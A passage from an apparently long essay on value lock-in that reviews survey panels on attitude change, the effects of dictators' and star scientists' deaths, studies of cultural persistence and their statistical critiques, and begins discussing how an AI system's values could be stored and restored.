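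Their subtraction seems to me to undercount. Any of the 257 who had truly changed should have kept the new answer, and only the others should have split evenly. That implies 37 true changes, since 37 plus half of the remaining 220 is 147. This is still only 1.6 per cent of the sample, but it is twice the figure they give, and a factor of two matters over long periods.

The exceptions included all six questions on gay rights, which showed lasting change in years when leading politicians were changing sides. Confidence in the executive branch changed the most, because a new president took office between two of the interviews and people were judging someone else. Lasting change was also more common in things people do publicly, such as attending church or belonging to a party, perhaps because other people, such as friends made at church, help to hold them to it.

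Younger people changed their views somewhat more than older people, but only on a minority of questions. Of the 108 questions that showed any updating, 22 showed a consistent difference by age. In most of those, the updating was concentrated among younger people, and for a few, including whether people can be trusted and whether one is liberal or conservative, it disappeared after age 30. Older people changed more on eight questions, including whether ageing parents should live with their children, on which people in their early twenties might not yet have a firm view.

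A second analysis of the same data found stronger support for settled dispositions. In *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*, Vaisey and Kiley (2021) analysed each panel separately, which gave 536 combinations of question and panel, and fitted models to all three of each respondent's answers instead of predicting only the last. The settled-dispositions model fitted better in 71 per cent of cases and the updating model in 16 per cent, with the rest inconclusive. The settled-dispositions model fitted better in all three panels for 69 questions, and the updating model did so for three, none of which measures a value (reading a newspaper, having a gun at home and going to a bar). On gender, civil liberties and social trust, between 86 and 91 per cent of cases favoured settled dispositions.

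These papers count a person as settled if their answers scatter around the same point, even if the person has no firm opinion and answers almost at random. Answers to some of the questions about race were so erratic that Kiley and Vaisey would not call them settled or updating. Opinion in the population can change even when individuals are settled.

If everybody moved five points in the same direction between interviews, their positions relative to each other would not change. The 2020 method would absorb the shift into a constant and detect no updating, a limit that Kiley and Vaisey acknowledge. The 2021 method allows a version of settled dispositions in which the average moves. So the test could favour settled dispositions even if a whole country changed its mind together.

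Kiley and Vaisey found weak updating on marijuana legalisation and concluded that replacement had driven the recent change. But according to Hout, support rose from 17 per cent in 1987 to 67 per cent in 2018, and people born after the 1950s differed little in any given year from those born in 1954. Newcomers who are barely more favourable than the middle-aged cannot raise the average by 50 points in three decades, so most of the rise must have come from existing adults changing their views. However, Vaisey and Kiley found that a model with no change in the average fitted 83 per cent of their cases acceptably, so large common shifts were not the rule over four years.

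### Longer panels and older people

Lersch (2023), in *Change in personal culture over the life course*, analyzed 428 measures of personal culture, such as attitudes and values, from six long-running panels in five countries. He found strong evidence that people keep changing in lasting ways throughout life, partly in response to earlier experiences. These changes were small compared with the stable differences between people, and answers fluctuated a good deal from year to year.

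This is only partly a contradiction. In *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture*, Edelmann, Kiley and colleagues (2023) trace the dispute to researchers' habit of testing competing models against each other. Those tests settle whether people change, but the more useful question is how much. In the abstract of a revised version, Edelmann and colleagues say sociologists of culture now largely agree that people sometimes shift substantially, but that lasting change in adulthood happens at a low rate for most attitudes, beliefs and practices.

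I think that is a fair summary of the field, but it is about why people differ from one another, which is a sociologist's question. Small lasting changes explain little of those differences, though they can still be very important to a population that has a long time to accumulate them.

Evidence on older people also counts against the idea that views freeze. Danigelis, Hardy and Cutler (2007), in *Population Aging, Intracohort Aging, and Sociopolitical Attitudes*, used 25 GSS surveys from 1972 to 2004 to measure how cohorts' attitudes changed at different stages of life. They argued against the stereotype that older people are inflexible or become more conservative as they age. Because their data follow cohorts rather than individuals, some of the change among the very old could come from higher death rates among people with certain opinions. Setionago (2026), in *How your personal values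 change as you age*, reports research finding that personal values more broadly also shift with age in predictable ways.

Predictable shifts don't necessarily change a society, because each generation may go through them in turn. But they mean that adults' values are less fixed than they appear in the four-year panels.

### From four years to a thousand

Suppose that 2 per cent of a person's dispositions changed permanently each decade, with every disposition equally likely to change. The share still unchanged after *n* decades would be 0.98^*n*. After an adult life of sixty years, 89 per cent would be unchanged, and researchers would call that person settled. After 1,000 years, about 13 per cent would be unchanged.

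No existing panel could reliably detect lasting change at a rate of two per cent a decade. That is about 0.4 per cent between interviews two years apart, or nine people in a sample of 2,259. Over the same interval, 257 people switched their answers to the abortion question, nearly all for reasons that didn't last. Yet small differences in the rate of lasting change have large effects later on.

| Dispositions changing for good per decade | Untouched after 100 years | After 500 years | After 1,000 years |
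|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 98% | 90% | 82% |
| 2% | 82% | 36% | 13% |
| 5% | 60% | 8% | 0.6% |

The bottom row corresponds to roughly one lasting change per hundred people every two years, which is about the level Kiley and Vaisey consider negligible.

Even an exact measurement of the present rate would not show how much of a person's dispositions would last 1,000 years. If half of them could never change and the other half changed at 4 per cent a decade, the overall rate in the first decade would again be 2 per cent, and a panel could not distinguish this person from the one in the table. But after 1,000 years, 51 per cent of this person's dispositions would be unchanged, compared with 13 per cent for the person in the table. Researchers would have to follow people for centuries to learn which case is real.

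Changing circumstances are another problem for the extrapolation. Vaisey and Kiley write that settled attitudes can still change permanently if circumstances do, and that such changes seem to be rare and confined to major public events. Their panels cover eight years in one country, during which a severe recession, a change of president and a rapid shift over gay marriage left traces in the data. A thousand years would include many more such events, some much larger, so one could reasonably expect the long-run rate of change to be higher than the rate in any quiet decade.

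Individuals could lose most of their old convictions while a society's average stayed the same, if their changes went in different directions and cancelled out. The average moves far only when the changes share a direction, as they did on same-sex relationships after 1991.

### People who live for centuries

One objection to extending human life is that very long lives would slow moral change. These survey results support that objection for some values, but much less for others.

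Where replacement caused nearly all of a change, long lives would have stopped it or slowed it to the pace of new births. If nobody had died, the Americans born before 1915 would still be alive, and most of them would presumably still think premarital sex always wrong. They might well have changed their views on same-sex relationships, since people of all ages did. An electorate that never died would therefore probably keep its old positions on matters that nobody was arguing about and shift on the few that had everyone's attention. Kiley and Vaisey note that public attention is limited, so only a few beliefs can change in that way in any one period. Over a thousand years, though, many could change.

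Much depends on how a person's rate of change varies with age, but the evidence runs out at the oldest ages, and the GSS records everyone over 89 as 89. If the rate stayed at 2 per cent a decade, a person aged 1,000 would have lost most of their youthful convictions. If it halved every century, as we might fear from the falling rate among novelists, about 67 per cent of those convictions would be unchanged after 1,000 years, and nearly all of that 67 per cent would never change.

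The effect of longer lives would also depend on why people settle in their views. If they become less changeable because the brain ages, a treatment that kept people physically young might also keep them open to persuasion, and a population of healthy 300-year-olds could be as changeable as today's students. Mannheim thought instead that people settle because they fit each new event into the experience they have already accumulated. If so, no treatment for the body would prevent settling, and longer lives would increase it. Researchers cannot distinguish these explanations using panels of people with ordinary lifespans, because bodily age and accumulated experience increase together.

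In either case, events in people's own lives make their views less likely to settle. Older adults revise their views about ageing parents and divorce law more often than young adults do, probably because by then they have a parent to look after or a marriage that has ended. Someone who lived for several centuries would go through many more such events, including some that no one has yet lived long enough to experience.

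## What changes when rulers and leading scientists die

A survey gives everyone's answers equal weight. Stalin's would have counted for less than a hundred-millionth of the Soviet average, although he decided much of what his country did. The deaths of people with that much power may change a society more than calculations based on cohort size suggest, and so may the deaths of people with another kind of authority, such as leading scientists.

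Comparing a country before and after a change of leader isn't enough to show whether the leader made a difference, because the country was often changing already. Voters dismiss presidents in recessions, and coups are rarer while the economy is growing. A fatal heart attack or plane crash removes one person at a time nobody chose, and leaves the laws, officials, citizens and neighbouring states as they were the day before. Economists treat such deaths as natural experiments because, as Olken (2012) explains in the lecture *Leaders*, the change of leader is then close to random. If the country then changes more than usual, the person who died had probably been making a difference.

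Each of these experiments measures the effect of one death in a society where everyone else still ages and dies, and knows they will. The experiments don't show what would happen if nobody died.

### Stalin, Mao and the average dictator

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman cite the economist Bryan Caplan's chapter *The totalitarian threat* (2008) for the view that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. In extracts posted on Econlib in 2005, Caplan points out that the Soviet state killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and that after Mao's death Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese return to fairly normal lives and began moving towards a market economy. Caplan asks whether totalitarian regimes were bound to be short-lived or whether the world was lucky. To last, a regime needs successors who believe in it. But while freer countries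 exist, it must either let its future leaders have contact with them, which demoralises those leaders, or fall dangerously behind. He concludes that the great technological danger is anything that helps to solve the problem of succession.

A reader's comment on Econlib's *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism Book Club Commentary, Part 6* suggests another possible mechanism, in which a founding dictator gets rid of everyone nearly as ruthless as he is, so his successor will be milder. North Korea might be an exception, because its rulers choose successors within the family and could pick equally brutal ones. Another participant, Alcorn, doubted that hereditary rule selects for brutality but allowed that a founder might trust a son enough to teach it to him.

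Stalin and Mao are only two cases, and nobody can say what their countries would have done if the two men had lived longer. Both had also been such extreme rulers that almost any change would have looked like moderation.

In an interview published as *Oxford's Anders Sandberg on solar flares, the annual risk of nuclear war* (Wiblin and Harris 2018), Anders Sandberg, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, described trying to estimate how ageing affects the time dictators spend in power. Using databases of political leaders, he fitted a Cox proportional hazards model, which estimates how a sitting leader's chance of soon losing power varies with age. He then modelled a world in which authoritarian leaders did not age. In the model, their average time in power rose by four years, from roughly 12.

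According to Sandberg, a new dictator runs a high risk of losing power because he has many enemies. The risk falls as he gets rid of competitors, stays low for a time and then slowly climbs, partly because of age. But few dictators die at home in bed. Most lose power to the dangerous people around them, who get tired of waiting.

He called this a little statistical model, and in 2023 *AGI and Lock-in* still listed the published results as forthcoming, so the four-year figure deserves some caution. The figure also depends on everyone else behaving as they do now. A general who expects the president to die within ten years may be content to wait, but might not be if the president were never going to die. However, the general might also be ageless, and would then lose less by waiting.

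Caplan thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that a Stalin who had stopped ageing would still be ruling Russia, according to the introduction to the same interview. Sandberg disagrees. If the risk of losing power is the same every year, an average reign of 16 years implies a yearly risk of about one in 16. At that rate, a dictator in power in 1953, when Stalin died, would have had less than a 2 per cent chance of still ruling 65 years later. Caplan's 80 per cent requires a yearly risk of about a third of one per cent, 18 times lower. Stalin's risk was surely below average, because he had held power for decades and had killed most of his rivals, but so large a difference is a strong claim to make about one man.

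The two can both be right about succession, however, because a dictator overthrown by his colleagues also has a successor. A country changes dictators about eight times a century if reigns last 12 years, and about six times if they last 16. Succession could therefore be the main way a dictatorship's ideology changes, even if ending old age prevented only a quarter of successions.

A rival explanation of the Soviet and Chinese changes gives less weight to the ruler. The Scholar's Stage essay *As the Generations Churn* attributes the cultural changes in both countries mainly to cohort replacement, arguing that most people's political outlook is largely settled by the age of 30. On this view, even if Stalin had never died, he would have had to recruit new officials every year, and they would have grown up in a different country from his. Caplan (2010) comes close to this view when he blames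 the Soviet collapse on leaders who lacked the old ruthlessness, and he quotes Edmund Burke's belief that governments perish only from their own weakness. Two cases are not enough to separate the ruler's influence from that of his officials, because in both countries the ruler and his officials were aging together.

### Growth, policy and regimes after a ruler's death

A larger number of deaths can at least show whether the ruler matters at all. In *Do Leaders Matter?*, Jones and Olken (2005) studied 1,108 national leaders from 130 countries who held power between 1945 and 2000, of whom 105 died in office. They excluded 28 assassinations, since assassins may be reacting to the state of the country. The remaining deaths were from natural causes or accidents, and they had the growth figures they needed for 57 of these.

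For each death, they compared average economic growth in the *T* years before with average growth in the *T* years after. They didn't ask whether growth went up or down, only whether it changed by more than that country's ordinary ups and downs would produce. Simplified a little, their model gives the variance of the difference, *D*, as

Var(*D*) = 2*σ*²/*T* + 2*θ*²(1 − *ρ*)

Here *σ*² is the variance of growth from year to year, *θ* is how much growth changes when leader quality changes by one standard deviation, and *ρ* is the correlation between one leader's quality and the next one's. If leaders make no difference, *θ* is zero and only the first term is left.

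Jones and Olken estimate *θ* at 1.5 percentage points of growth a year, which is large but would be impossible to see in a single country. If growth has a standard deviation of 5 points from year to year and *T* is five years, chance alone gives *D* a standard deviation of 3.2 points, and including the effect of leaders raises it only to 3.8. Jones and Olken therefore needed dozens of deaths to detect the effect.

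That figure assumes that *ρ* is zero, meaning that each new leader is no more like the last than a stranger would be. If *ρ* were 0.5, the same data would imply an effect of 2.1 points. If every ruler installed an exact copy of himself, *ρ* would be 1, the second term would vanish, and the data would show no effect from the deaths, however much rulers mattered. So a positive result means that successors differed from the people they replaced, at least in some way that affected growth.

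Jones and Olken found that economic growth changed when autocrats died, especially where no parties or legislatures could contest the ruler's power. They found no effect in democracies, but they could have missed a modest one, because growth is erratic and splitting 57 deaths into two groups leaves few in each. Monetary policy changed substantially under the new leaders. The evidence on taxes, spending and trade was ambiguous. There was no unusual change in civil or foreign wars, but these are too rare for a good test.

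These findings don't measure values directly. Rulers with the same convictions can run an economy well or badly, and growth can be the same under rulers whose convictions are opposed. Policy is closer to a measure of values, but a new ruler who prints less money may simply have a better finance minister. Jones and Olken show that replacing one person can change the course of an autocracy, which any argument based on rulers' deaths has to assume.

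In *When Dictators Die*, the political scientists Andrea Kendall-Taylor and Erica Frantz examine whether regimes survive a ruler's death in office, a question closer to ideology. They argue that, unlike most changes of leader, death in office does not create an opportunity for regime change, and the system the ruler built usually stays in place. When they wrote, 11 of the world's 55 dictators were at least 69 years old and in varying stages of declining health, but they argue that this should not encourage anyone hoping for more democracies.

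Caplan's own two examples fit this finding, though it seems to contradict him. The Soviet Communist Party stayed in power for 38 years after Stalin's death, and the Chinese Communist Party still governs after Mao's. A researcher who recorded only whether the regime fell would enter both deaths as "no change", although the killing in the Soviet Union and the economic system in China changed enormously. Because regimes can survive by changing what they do, counting only their falls understates the change in values after a ruler dies, while measuring growth may pick up changes that have nothing to do with values.

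A death in old age also differs from a sudden one because the ruler's party can prepare for it, and may have agreed on an heir years before. Jones and Olken's method requires only that the economy can't prepare for the exact date of death, even if the president is sick. Because rulers age, regimes get practice at succession that they would never get under an ageless ruler. If an ageless ruler did fall, perhaps in a coup, the break might be sharper.

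### Planck's principle

Sandberg expects life extension to do more harm in universities than in dictatorships, because an ageless professor would keep getting better at academic intrigue. The physicist Max Planck made a similar point about professors who do age. He wrote that a new scientific truth wins because "its opponents eventually die, and a new generation grows up" already familiar with it, not because it convinces those opponents.

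Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) report in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* that tests have consistently found little support for the idea that established scientists are slower than novices to accept a revolutionary theory. They suggest that scientists have a lot to lose by resisting or ignoring such a theory once it has emerged. Ordinary research within an accepted framework leaves more room for politics, so they looked for Planck's effect there, in the academic life sciences.

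Azoulay and his co-authors began with 12,935 elite American life scientists, about 5 per cent of the profession, chosen for their funding, citations, patents, prizes and similar marks of success. Of these, 452 died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research, at a median age of 61. Death was sudden for 41 per cent of them. To identify the small subfields each had worked in, they took the papers from the five years before death on which the scientist was last author (the place life scientists give to the head of the laboratory). They then used a program that finds articles on similar subjects without using information about who cites or works with whom.

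The biologist Ira Herskowitz, for instance, died of pancreatic cancer in 2003. One of his subfields consists of the 72 articles the program matched to a yeast paper his laboratory published in *Science* in 1998. For comparison, the researchers found ten other *Science* papers from that year, including one about hepatitis C, that had similar numbers of authors and citations and a living last author of similar age. Doing the same for all 452 scientists gave 3,076 subfields that had lost a star and 31,142 that hadn't. Publication in both sets had followed similar trends up to the year of death.

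After a star scientist died, papers by former co-authors, who had written about 11 per cent of each subfield's output, became much scarcer. Papers by everyone else increased relative to the comparison subfields, by 8.6 per cent in the working-paper version of the study by Azoulay and colleagues. These additional papers drew on different earlier work and were unusually likely to be highly cited. To the researchers' surprise, they came mostly from scientists in other fields rather than from the star's rivals within the subfield.

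In the raw averages, activity was already falling in both sets of subfields from about two years before the death. It fell less steeply where a star had died, so the "increase" means that newcomers slowed a decline.

The stars do not seem to have kept others out by controlling grants or journals. Fewer than one in a hundred sat on the panels that review grant applications for the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of such research. Azoulay and his co-authors think outsiders were reluctant to challenge a star, and most of the new entry did occur in subfields that had lost an especially accomplished one. Fewer outsiders came in where the star's collaborators were a close-knit group or were in a position to limit access to money or publication. A school of thought can thus survive its founder, as Kendall-Taylor and Frantz say a regime does, if the founder leaves behind people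 able to defend it.

This supports only part of what Planck wrote, because the people who moved in were already working on something else, rather than being a new generation that had grown up with a new truth. That matters for the argument from turnover. In simple cohort arithmetic, a death only takes one opinion out of the average, but here it also let other people act on ideas they already had. A star who retired or changed subjects might make as much room as one who died. For a world without ageing, Sandberg suggests a term limit, perhaps a rule that nobody may keep the same job for more than a century.

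Publications show which questions scientists choose to work on, and those choices reflect people's aims more closely than economic growth does. But a biologist who moves from one yeast gene to another has not changed her values, and the researchers warn against applying their results even to mathematics or particle physics, where people collaborate differently. If senior people in a church or a political party deter challengers in the same way, their deaths might have a similar effect on doctrine, but this is a guess by analogy because the study did not measure doctrine.

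### A long average or a few very long reigns

Sandberg's four extra years is an average, so among 100 dictators, each might rule four years longer, or two might rule 200 years longer and the other 98 no longer at all. The second outcome is far worse for lock-in, because a ruler who leaves after 16 years has not fixed anything for long. Yoav Ravid made the related point, in a comment on Howard's *Forever Leaders* (2024), that dictators differ from democratic leaders more in how much their time in power varies than in how long it lasts on average.

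Sandberg's data cannot show which of the two worlds is more likely. Every ruler in the data aged, so the risk facing someone who has been in power for 150 years has to be extrapolated.

Even a small share of very durable rulers would matter. Suppose, hypothetically, that each new dictator had a 2 per cent chance of being very durable and that the others lasted 12 years. Among 55 dictators, the chance of at least one durable ruler would be about two in three. In any single country, that chance would pass 50 per cent after 35 rulers, or roughly four centuries. Because durable rulers would stay while the others were replaced, the share of dictatorships under durable rulers would keep growing.

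To have an even chance of ruling for 1,000 years, a dictator would need a yearly risk of losing power of about 0.07 per cent. The average dictator's risk is about 8 per cent. Sandberg estimates that ending old age would lower it to about 6 per cent, which is still some 90 times too high. The rest of the reduction would have to come from protection against colleagues, revolt and invasion, and a ruler copied as software would be safe from only some of these.

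Rulers may be getting better at staying in power without any help from medicine. Jacob Nyrup of the University of Oslo reports that the average age of dictators has risen from 55 to 65 since 1950, while that of democratic leaders has stayed near 55, which he attributes to regular turnover in democracies. The explanations he examines for the rise among dictators include longer lives and better strategies for staying in power. If better strategies are the cause, dictators' risk of being removed from office, which is larger than their risk of dying in it, is shrinking.

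On Econlib in 2008, Caplan repeated his estimate of a 5 per cent chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge within the next thousand years and then last for a thousand years or more, and he admitted that it involved guesswork. Such a government would have no richer and freer neighbours to demoralise its future leaders. The estimate is for governments, not individual rulers, and no ruler would need to live for a thousand years if each could pass the same convictions to the next.

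## Values that have survived many generations

A value can outlast the people who hold it if each generation passes it to the next. Suppose that parents who hold a value pass it to a child with probability *f*, and that a family that loses it never regains it. The chance that the value survives *n* generations in a family line is then *f*^*n*. At 25 years per generation, a thousand years is 40 generations, so the chance of surviving that long is *f*^40.

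| Chance of passing it on (*f*) | Unbroken after 100 years | After 600 years | After 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 66% | 8% | 1.5% |
| 0.95 | 81% | 29% | 13% |
| 0.99 | 96% | 79% | 67% |
| 0.999 | 99.6% | 98% | 96% |

Even in a very traditional society where parents pass a value on to their children 19 times out of 20, only about one line of descent in eight would still have it without a break after a thousand years. By this arithmetic, values fade over the generations unless transmission is nearly perfect, as it is when a computer copies a file.

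The weak point is the assumption that a family never recovers a value it has lost. Children also learn from neighbours, teachers, priests and books, so a child may learn the value from any of them even if the parents have lost it.

### Parents and everyone else

Around 2000 the economists Alberto Bisin and Thierry Verdier built a model of how traits pass from parents and the wider society to children. Parents try to pass on their own trait and succeed with probability *d*. If they fail, the child copies someone picked at random from the whole society. If a share *q* of people hold the trait, a holder's child acquires it with probability *d* + (1 − *d*)*q*.

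Suppose 90 per cent of a town holds a value, and all parents, holders or not, pass on their own position half the time. A holder's child acquires the value with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.95, the figure that gave 13 per cent in the table. Children of non-holders acquire it from neighbours with probability 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. The next generation's share is therefore 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.45, or exactly 90 per cent again. After forty generations, most families will have lost the value at least once, but 90 per cent of the town will still hold it.

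If holders succeed with probability *d* and non-holders with probability *d*′, the share changes in each generation by

*q*(1 − *q*)(*d* − *d*′).

So only the difference between the two sides' failure rates matters, not how often parents fail overall. Even a small difference is enough, since the effect repeats in every generation.

Bisin and Verdier also let parents choose how hard they try to pass on their own trait. Parents in the model want children who share the trait, even if it is useless or harmful, as Voigtländer and Voth point out in *Persecution Perpetuated*. Minority parents cannot rely on their neighbours to pass it on, so they try harder, and the trait recovers when it becomes rare. This may help explain how small religious communities last for centuries among much larger ones. But if parents everywhere were alike, the same effect would pull every town towards the same mixture,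 so it is a poor explanation of why neighbouring towns stay different.

Schools and churches can teach a value to children whose parents don't hold it, and this teaching need not become less effective as the value becomes rarer. If, in each generation, 5 per cent of children whose parents hold the value abandon it, and a school passes it on to 20 per cent of children whose parents don't, the share of people who hold it settles at 0.2 / (0.05 + 0.2), or 80 per cent. Without the school, the share falls towards zero. Teachers also die and have to be replaced, but a school can choose and train its teachers more strictly than a town can choose its parents.

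### Six centuries in German towns

When the Black Death reached Germany in 1348, many Christians accused the Jews of poisoning wells, and in many towns they murdered the Jewish inhabitants. Other towns had no such violence. Mobs attacked the Jews of Göppingen, for instance, while those of nearby Kirchheim were unharmed. Voigtländer and Voth (2012) identified 325 towns that had a Jewish community both then and between the world wars, and for which records show clearly whether a pogrom took place during the plague. Pogroms took place in 235 of them. The researchers then compared the two groups of towns after Germany's defeat in 1918, which again made violence against Jews more likely across the country.

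| Sign of antisemitism | Towns with a plague-era pogrom | Towns without one |
|---|---|---|
| Pogrom in the 1920s | 8.2% of towns | 1.1% of towns |
| Nazi vote, May 1928 | 4.0% | 2.7% |
| Vote for the antisemitic DVFP, May 1924 | 8.4% | 7.2% |
| Jews deported, per 100 living there in 1933 | 35.6 | 24.2 |
| Letters to the Nazi paper *Der Stürmer*, per 10,000 inhabitants | 0.86 | 0.59 |
| Synagogue damaged or destroyed in 1938 | 93.8% of towns | 79.1% of towns |

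All six differences are in the same direction, and all but the 1924 vote remained statistically significant after the researchers controlled for a town's size and its shares of Protestants and Jews. Jewish communities had largely disappeared from Germany by 1550 and did not return in larger numbers until the seventeenth century, so hostility toward Jews must have survived in many places where none lived.

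The past had a detectable but small effect on these towns. The difference in the first row is the most striking but also the most fragile, because the 1.1 per cent is one town out of 88. A second such town would have cut the ratio between the groups from about seven to under four. The other differences rest on more data but are modest. The correlation between a plague-era pogrom and the Nazi vote of 1928 is 0.13, so the medieval event accounts for less than 2 per cent of the variation between towns. Some of that weakness comes from the measurement, because a pogrom is a crude record of what townspeople felt. Still, of the 232 towns with a medieval pogrom and usable records for the 1920s, 213 saw no attack in that decade.

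Voigtländer and Voth think that festivals and images helped to pass on hatred of Jews. Passion plays blamed Jews for killing God, churches displayed obscene sculptures of them, and the Bavarian town of Deggendorf celebrated its 1337 attack on Jews every year until 1968. Even a child with tolerant parents would have encountered all this. The accusations changed over time. In 1349 people accused Jews of poisoning wells, and after 1918 they blamed them for the lost war and the revolution. The readiness to blame Jews lasted, but it may have been part of a general hatred of minorities, which the researchers cannot distinguish from antisemitism.

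In the trading cities of the Hanseatic League in northern Germany, a plague-era pogrom predicts essentially nothing about antisemitism in the twentieth century. The link is also much weaker than elsewhere in southern towns open to trade and in cities that grew quickly after 1750. Those cities grew because people moved in, and Voigtländer and Voth conclude that antisemitism persisted in other places partly because people rarely moved.

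A simple calculation shows how migration can erode a town's distinct values. If newcomers make up a share *m* of each generation and hold the country's average views, the gap between the town's views and the rest of the country's shrinks by a factor of 1 − *m* each generation. According to Prussian statistics, migration was about 2 per cent per generation before 1820. Over the roughly 19 generations from 1350 to 1820, that rate would leave 68 per cent of the original gap, while a rate of 20 per cent would leave 1.4 per cent. People died and were replaced at about the same rate in slow-growing towns as in fast-growing ones, but in slow-growing towns their replacements were mostly their own descendants.

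### Ploughs and climates

In *On the Origins of Gender Roles*, Alesina, Giuliano and Nunn (2013) tested the old idea that plough farming shaped beliefs about gender. Ploughing takes more upper-body strength than hoeing, so where farmers adopted the plough, men took over the fields, women worked at home, and people came to think of this division as proper. The researchers found that the descendants of plough-using societies hold less equal views about gender today, and that fewer of their women have jobs, enter politics or run businesses.

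Perhaps societies that already kept women at home were quicker to adopt the plough. To address this, Alesina and colleagues used differences in how well soil and climate suited the crops that gained most from ploughing, which attitudes could not have caused, and their results held. They also studied children of immigrants who grew up in the same country, under the same laws and in the same labour market, and report that those with plough-using ancestors had less equal beliefs about gender. This is the most direct evidence that families or immigrant communities pass the attitude on, although the ancestors of different immigrants differed in many ways besides their tools.

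American views on the male breadwinner, however, changed a great deal within the lifetimes of people now alive. Both findings can be true because persistence studies measure gaps between groups, while surveys over time measure what the whole population thinks. Suppose 80 per cent of one group and 60 per cent of another think wives should stay at home, and support then falls by 50 points in both. A persistence study would still find the 20-point gap, while a historian would describe a large change in attitudes. The survival of old differences is therefore weaker evidence for lasting values than it looks, though it does show that births and deaths alone need not erase differences between peoples.

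Some societies also hold on to their customs more firmly than others. Giuliano and Nunn (2021), in *Understanding Cultural Persistence and Change*, tested whether a stable environment explains this. Customs are more likely to be worth copying when children grow up in conditions similar to those in which their ancestors developed them. Giuliano and Nunn measured how much the climate varied from one 20-year generation to the next between the years 500 and 1900. Populations whose ancestors lived with more variation attach less importance to tradition today, and their cultures have persisted less. The estimates were similar when they compared people from different ethnic groups living in the same country.

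In the transmission model, *f* would then depend on how fast the surroundings change. A society could keep its values for many generations while its surroundings were stable, then lose them within a few generations once change sped up, even if birth and death rates stayed the same.

The climate result is now in some doubt. Bertoli, Clerc and colleagues (2026), in a replication under the same title, found major inconsistencies between Giuliano and Nunn's description of their individual-level analysis and the code that produced it. Giuliano and Nunn's published correction dealt with some of them. According to Bertoli and colleagues, others remain and affect a substantial portion of the observations, and making the code match the text gives "a more nuanced relationship" between climate and tradition.

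### Neighbours resemble each other

A broader objection to nearly all research of this kind is that places near each other tend to be alike in almost everything, so two unrelated maps will often seem to match. Italy's north differs from its south in income, trust and many other ways, and almost any historical difference between the two will "predict" them all.

Conley and Kelly (2024), in *The Standard Errors of Persistence*, show how large the problem can be. They scattered 250 imaginary towns over a square and gave each town two made-up characteristics, generated independently but similar among neighbours. They tested for an association between the two in the ordinary way, and repeated this many times. The *t*-statistic, which is an estimate divided by its standard error, should exceed 2 in only about one test in 20. It exceeded 2 in 38 per cent of their simulations and 4 in 8 per cent.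 Values of 4 or more are common in persistence studies, and researchers have taken them as proof that the past still affects the present.

Conley and Kelly then re-tested one leading result from each of 30 published studies. They first added a simple geographical trend. In a stricter test, they allowed for more flexible regional patterns and grouped the places into a few large blocks instead of treating each as an independent case. The figures below are *p*-values, the probability of finding an association at least as strong if none existed. Researchers conventionally want them below 0.05.

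| Study | Places in the strict test | As published | Simple trend added | Strict test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pogroms in German towns | 320 | 0.012 | 0.012 | 0.07 |
| Plough and gender roles | 139 | below 0.001 | 0.045 | 0.18 |
| Climate and tradition | 72 | 0.011 | 0.28 | 0.07 |

Only two of the 30 studies passed the strict test at the usual level, and none of these three did. Conley and Kelly insist that this does not disprove anyone's findings. With so few independent pieces of territory, a real effect can easily fail to reach significance, and they write of the legacies of history that "we just cannot tell with the data at hand". Kelly's earlier paper, *Understanding Persistence*, found that simple checks for geographical trends typically cut the effects by more than half.

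Of the three, the German study holds up best. Adding a simple trend doesn't change its result, probably because pogrom towns and peaceful towns were close together. Voigtländer and Voth also compared each pogrom town with its nearest neighbours, typically about 20 miles away, and found differences of similar size.

In *Persistence*, Voth (2020) defends the field against its critics. He accepts that researchers sometimes credit the wrong cause or adjust an analysis until it gives a publishable result, but he questions whether the statistical critiques are valid and concludes that persistence is real. He wants researchers to study how it works and when it breaks down. The two sides have since moved closer on method. In *Testing and Correcting for Spatial Unit Roots in Regression Analysis*, Becker, Boll and Voth (2026) provide software that detects and corrects an extreme form of the resemblance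 between neighbours, which they acknowledge can produce spurious results.

Even a real link between past and present may have nothing to do with values. A harbour or a mountain range can push each new generation into the same habits without anybody teaching them. *Persistence a critical review* (2023), published on the website of MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, therefore treats the survival of old differences, their causes and the role of culture as three separate questions. In the handbook version of *Persistence*, Voth himself complains of a "ritualistic invocation of cultural mechanisms" and asks researchers to take economic geography seriously. Voigtländer and Voth did check for such influences. Of the medieval features they examined, including navigable rivers, market rights and rule by a bishop, only membership of the Hanseatic League helped to predict twentieth-century antisemitism.

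### The same words, different requirements

All these calculations assume that an observer can tell whether a child has the same value as its parents. That is hard to judge when the value is passed down as a text. The Eighth Amendment to the United States Constitution has forbidden "cruel and unusual punishments" in the same words since 1791. Yet the Congress that proposed the amendment passed a criminal law the following year that prescribed death for forging government securities and public whipping for theft. Its members evidently saw no conflict. In 1958 Chief Justice Earl Warren wrote that the amendment must draw its meaning from evolving standards of decency, and in 2005 the Supreme Court ruled that it forbids executing anyone for a crime committed before the age of 18.

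Judged by its wording, or by how many Americans revere the Constitution, the ban on cruel and unusual punishments has been passed down perfectly for more than two centuries. But the value has changed a great deal in which punishments it allows. The reverse happened in the German towns, where the stated reasons for hating Jews changed while the hatred survived.

A fixed text can still slow drift, because people can go back to it. Some American judges argue that courts should apply the amendment as people understood it in 1791, which they can do only because the words and the old statutes survive. Whether they prevail depends on who sits on the court, and that changes as judges are replaced. A perfect copy of a written rule, on paper or on a computer, preserves the words, but somebody still has to decide what they require in cases the authors never saw.

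## How an AI system's values could be stored and restored

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest in *AGI and Lock-in* that an old rule would be easier to interpret if it were stored with a mind that understood it. They observe that writing lets the dead influence the living, but that the people who wrote the Bible recorded too little of their views for anyone now to work out what they would have thought about a new technology. A stored mind would keep far more. It might be an emulation, which is a copy of one person's brain running as software, or a newly designed AGI that had gone through difficult cases with an institution's founders until it knew what they meant by a phrase such as "preserving democracy".

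To preserve an AI system's values, an institution would copy its weights, store the copies far apart, compare and repair them, and move them to new hardware as the old wore out. It would occasionally restart the original to judge a new case or to check a later version against it. Archivists have long done all of this with ordinary data, except the restarting, and their experience is less encouraging than the calculations suggest.

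### Majority votes

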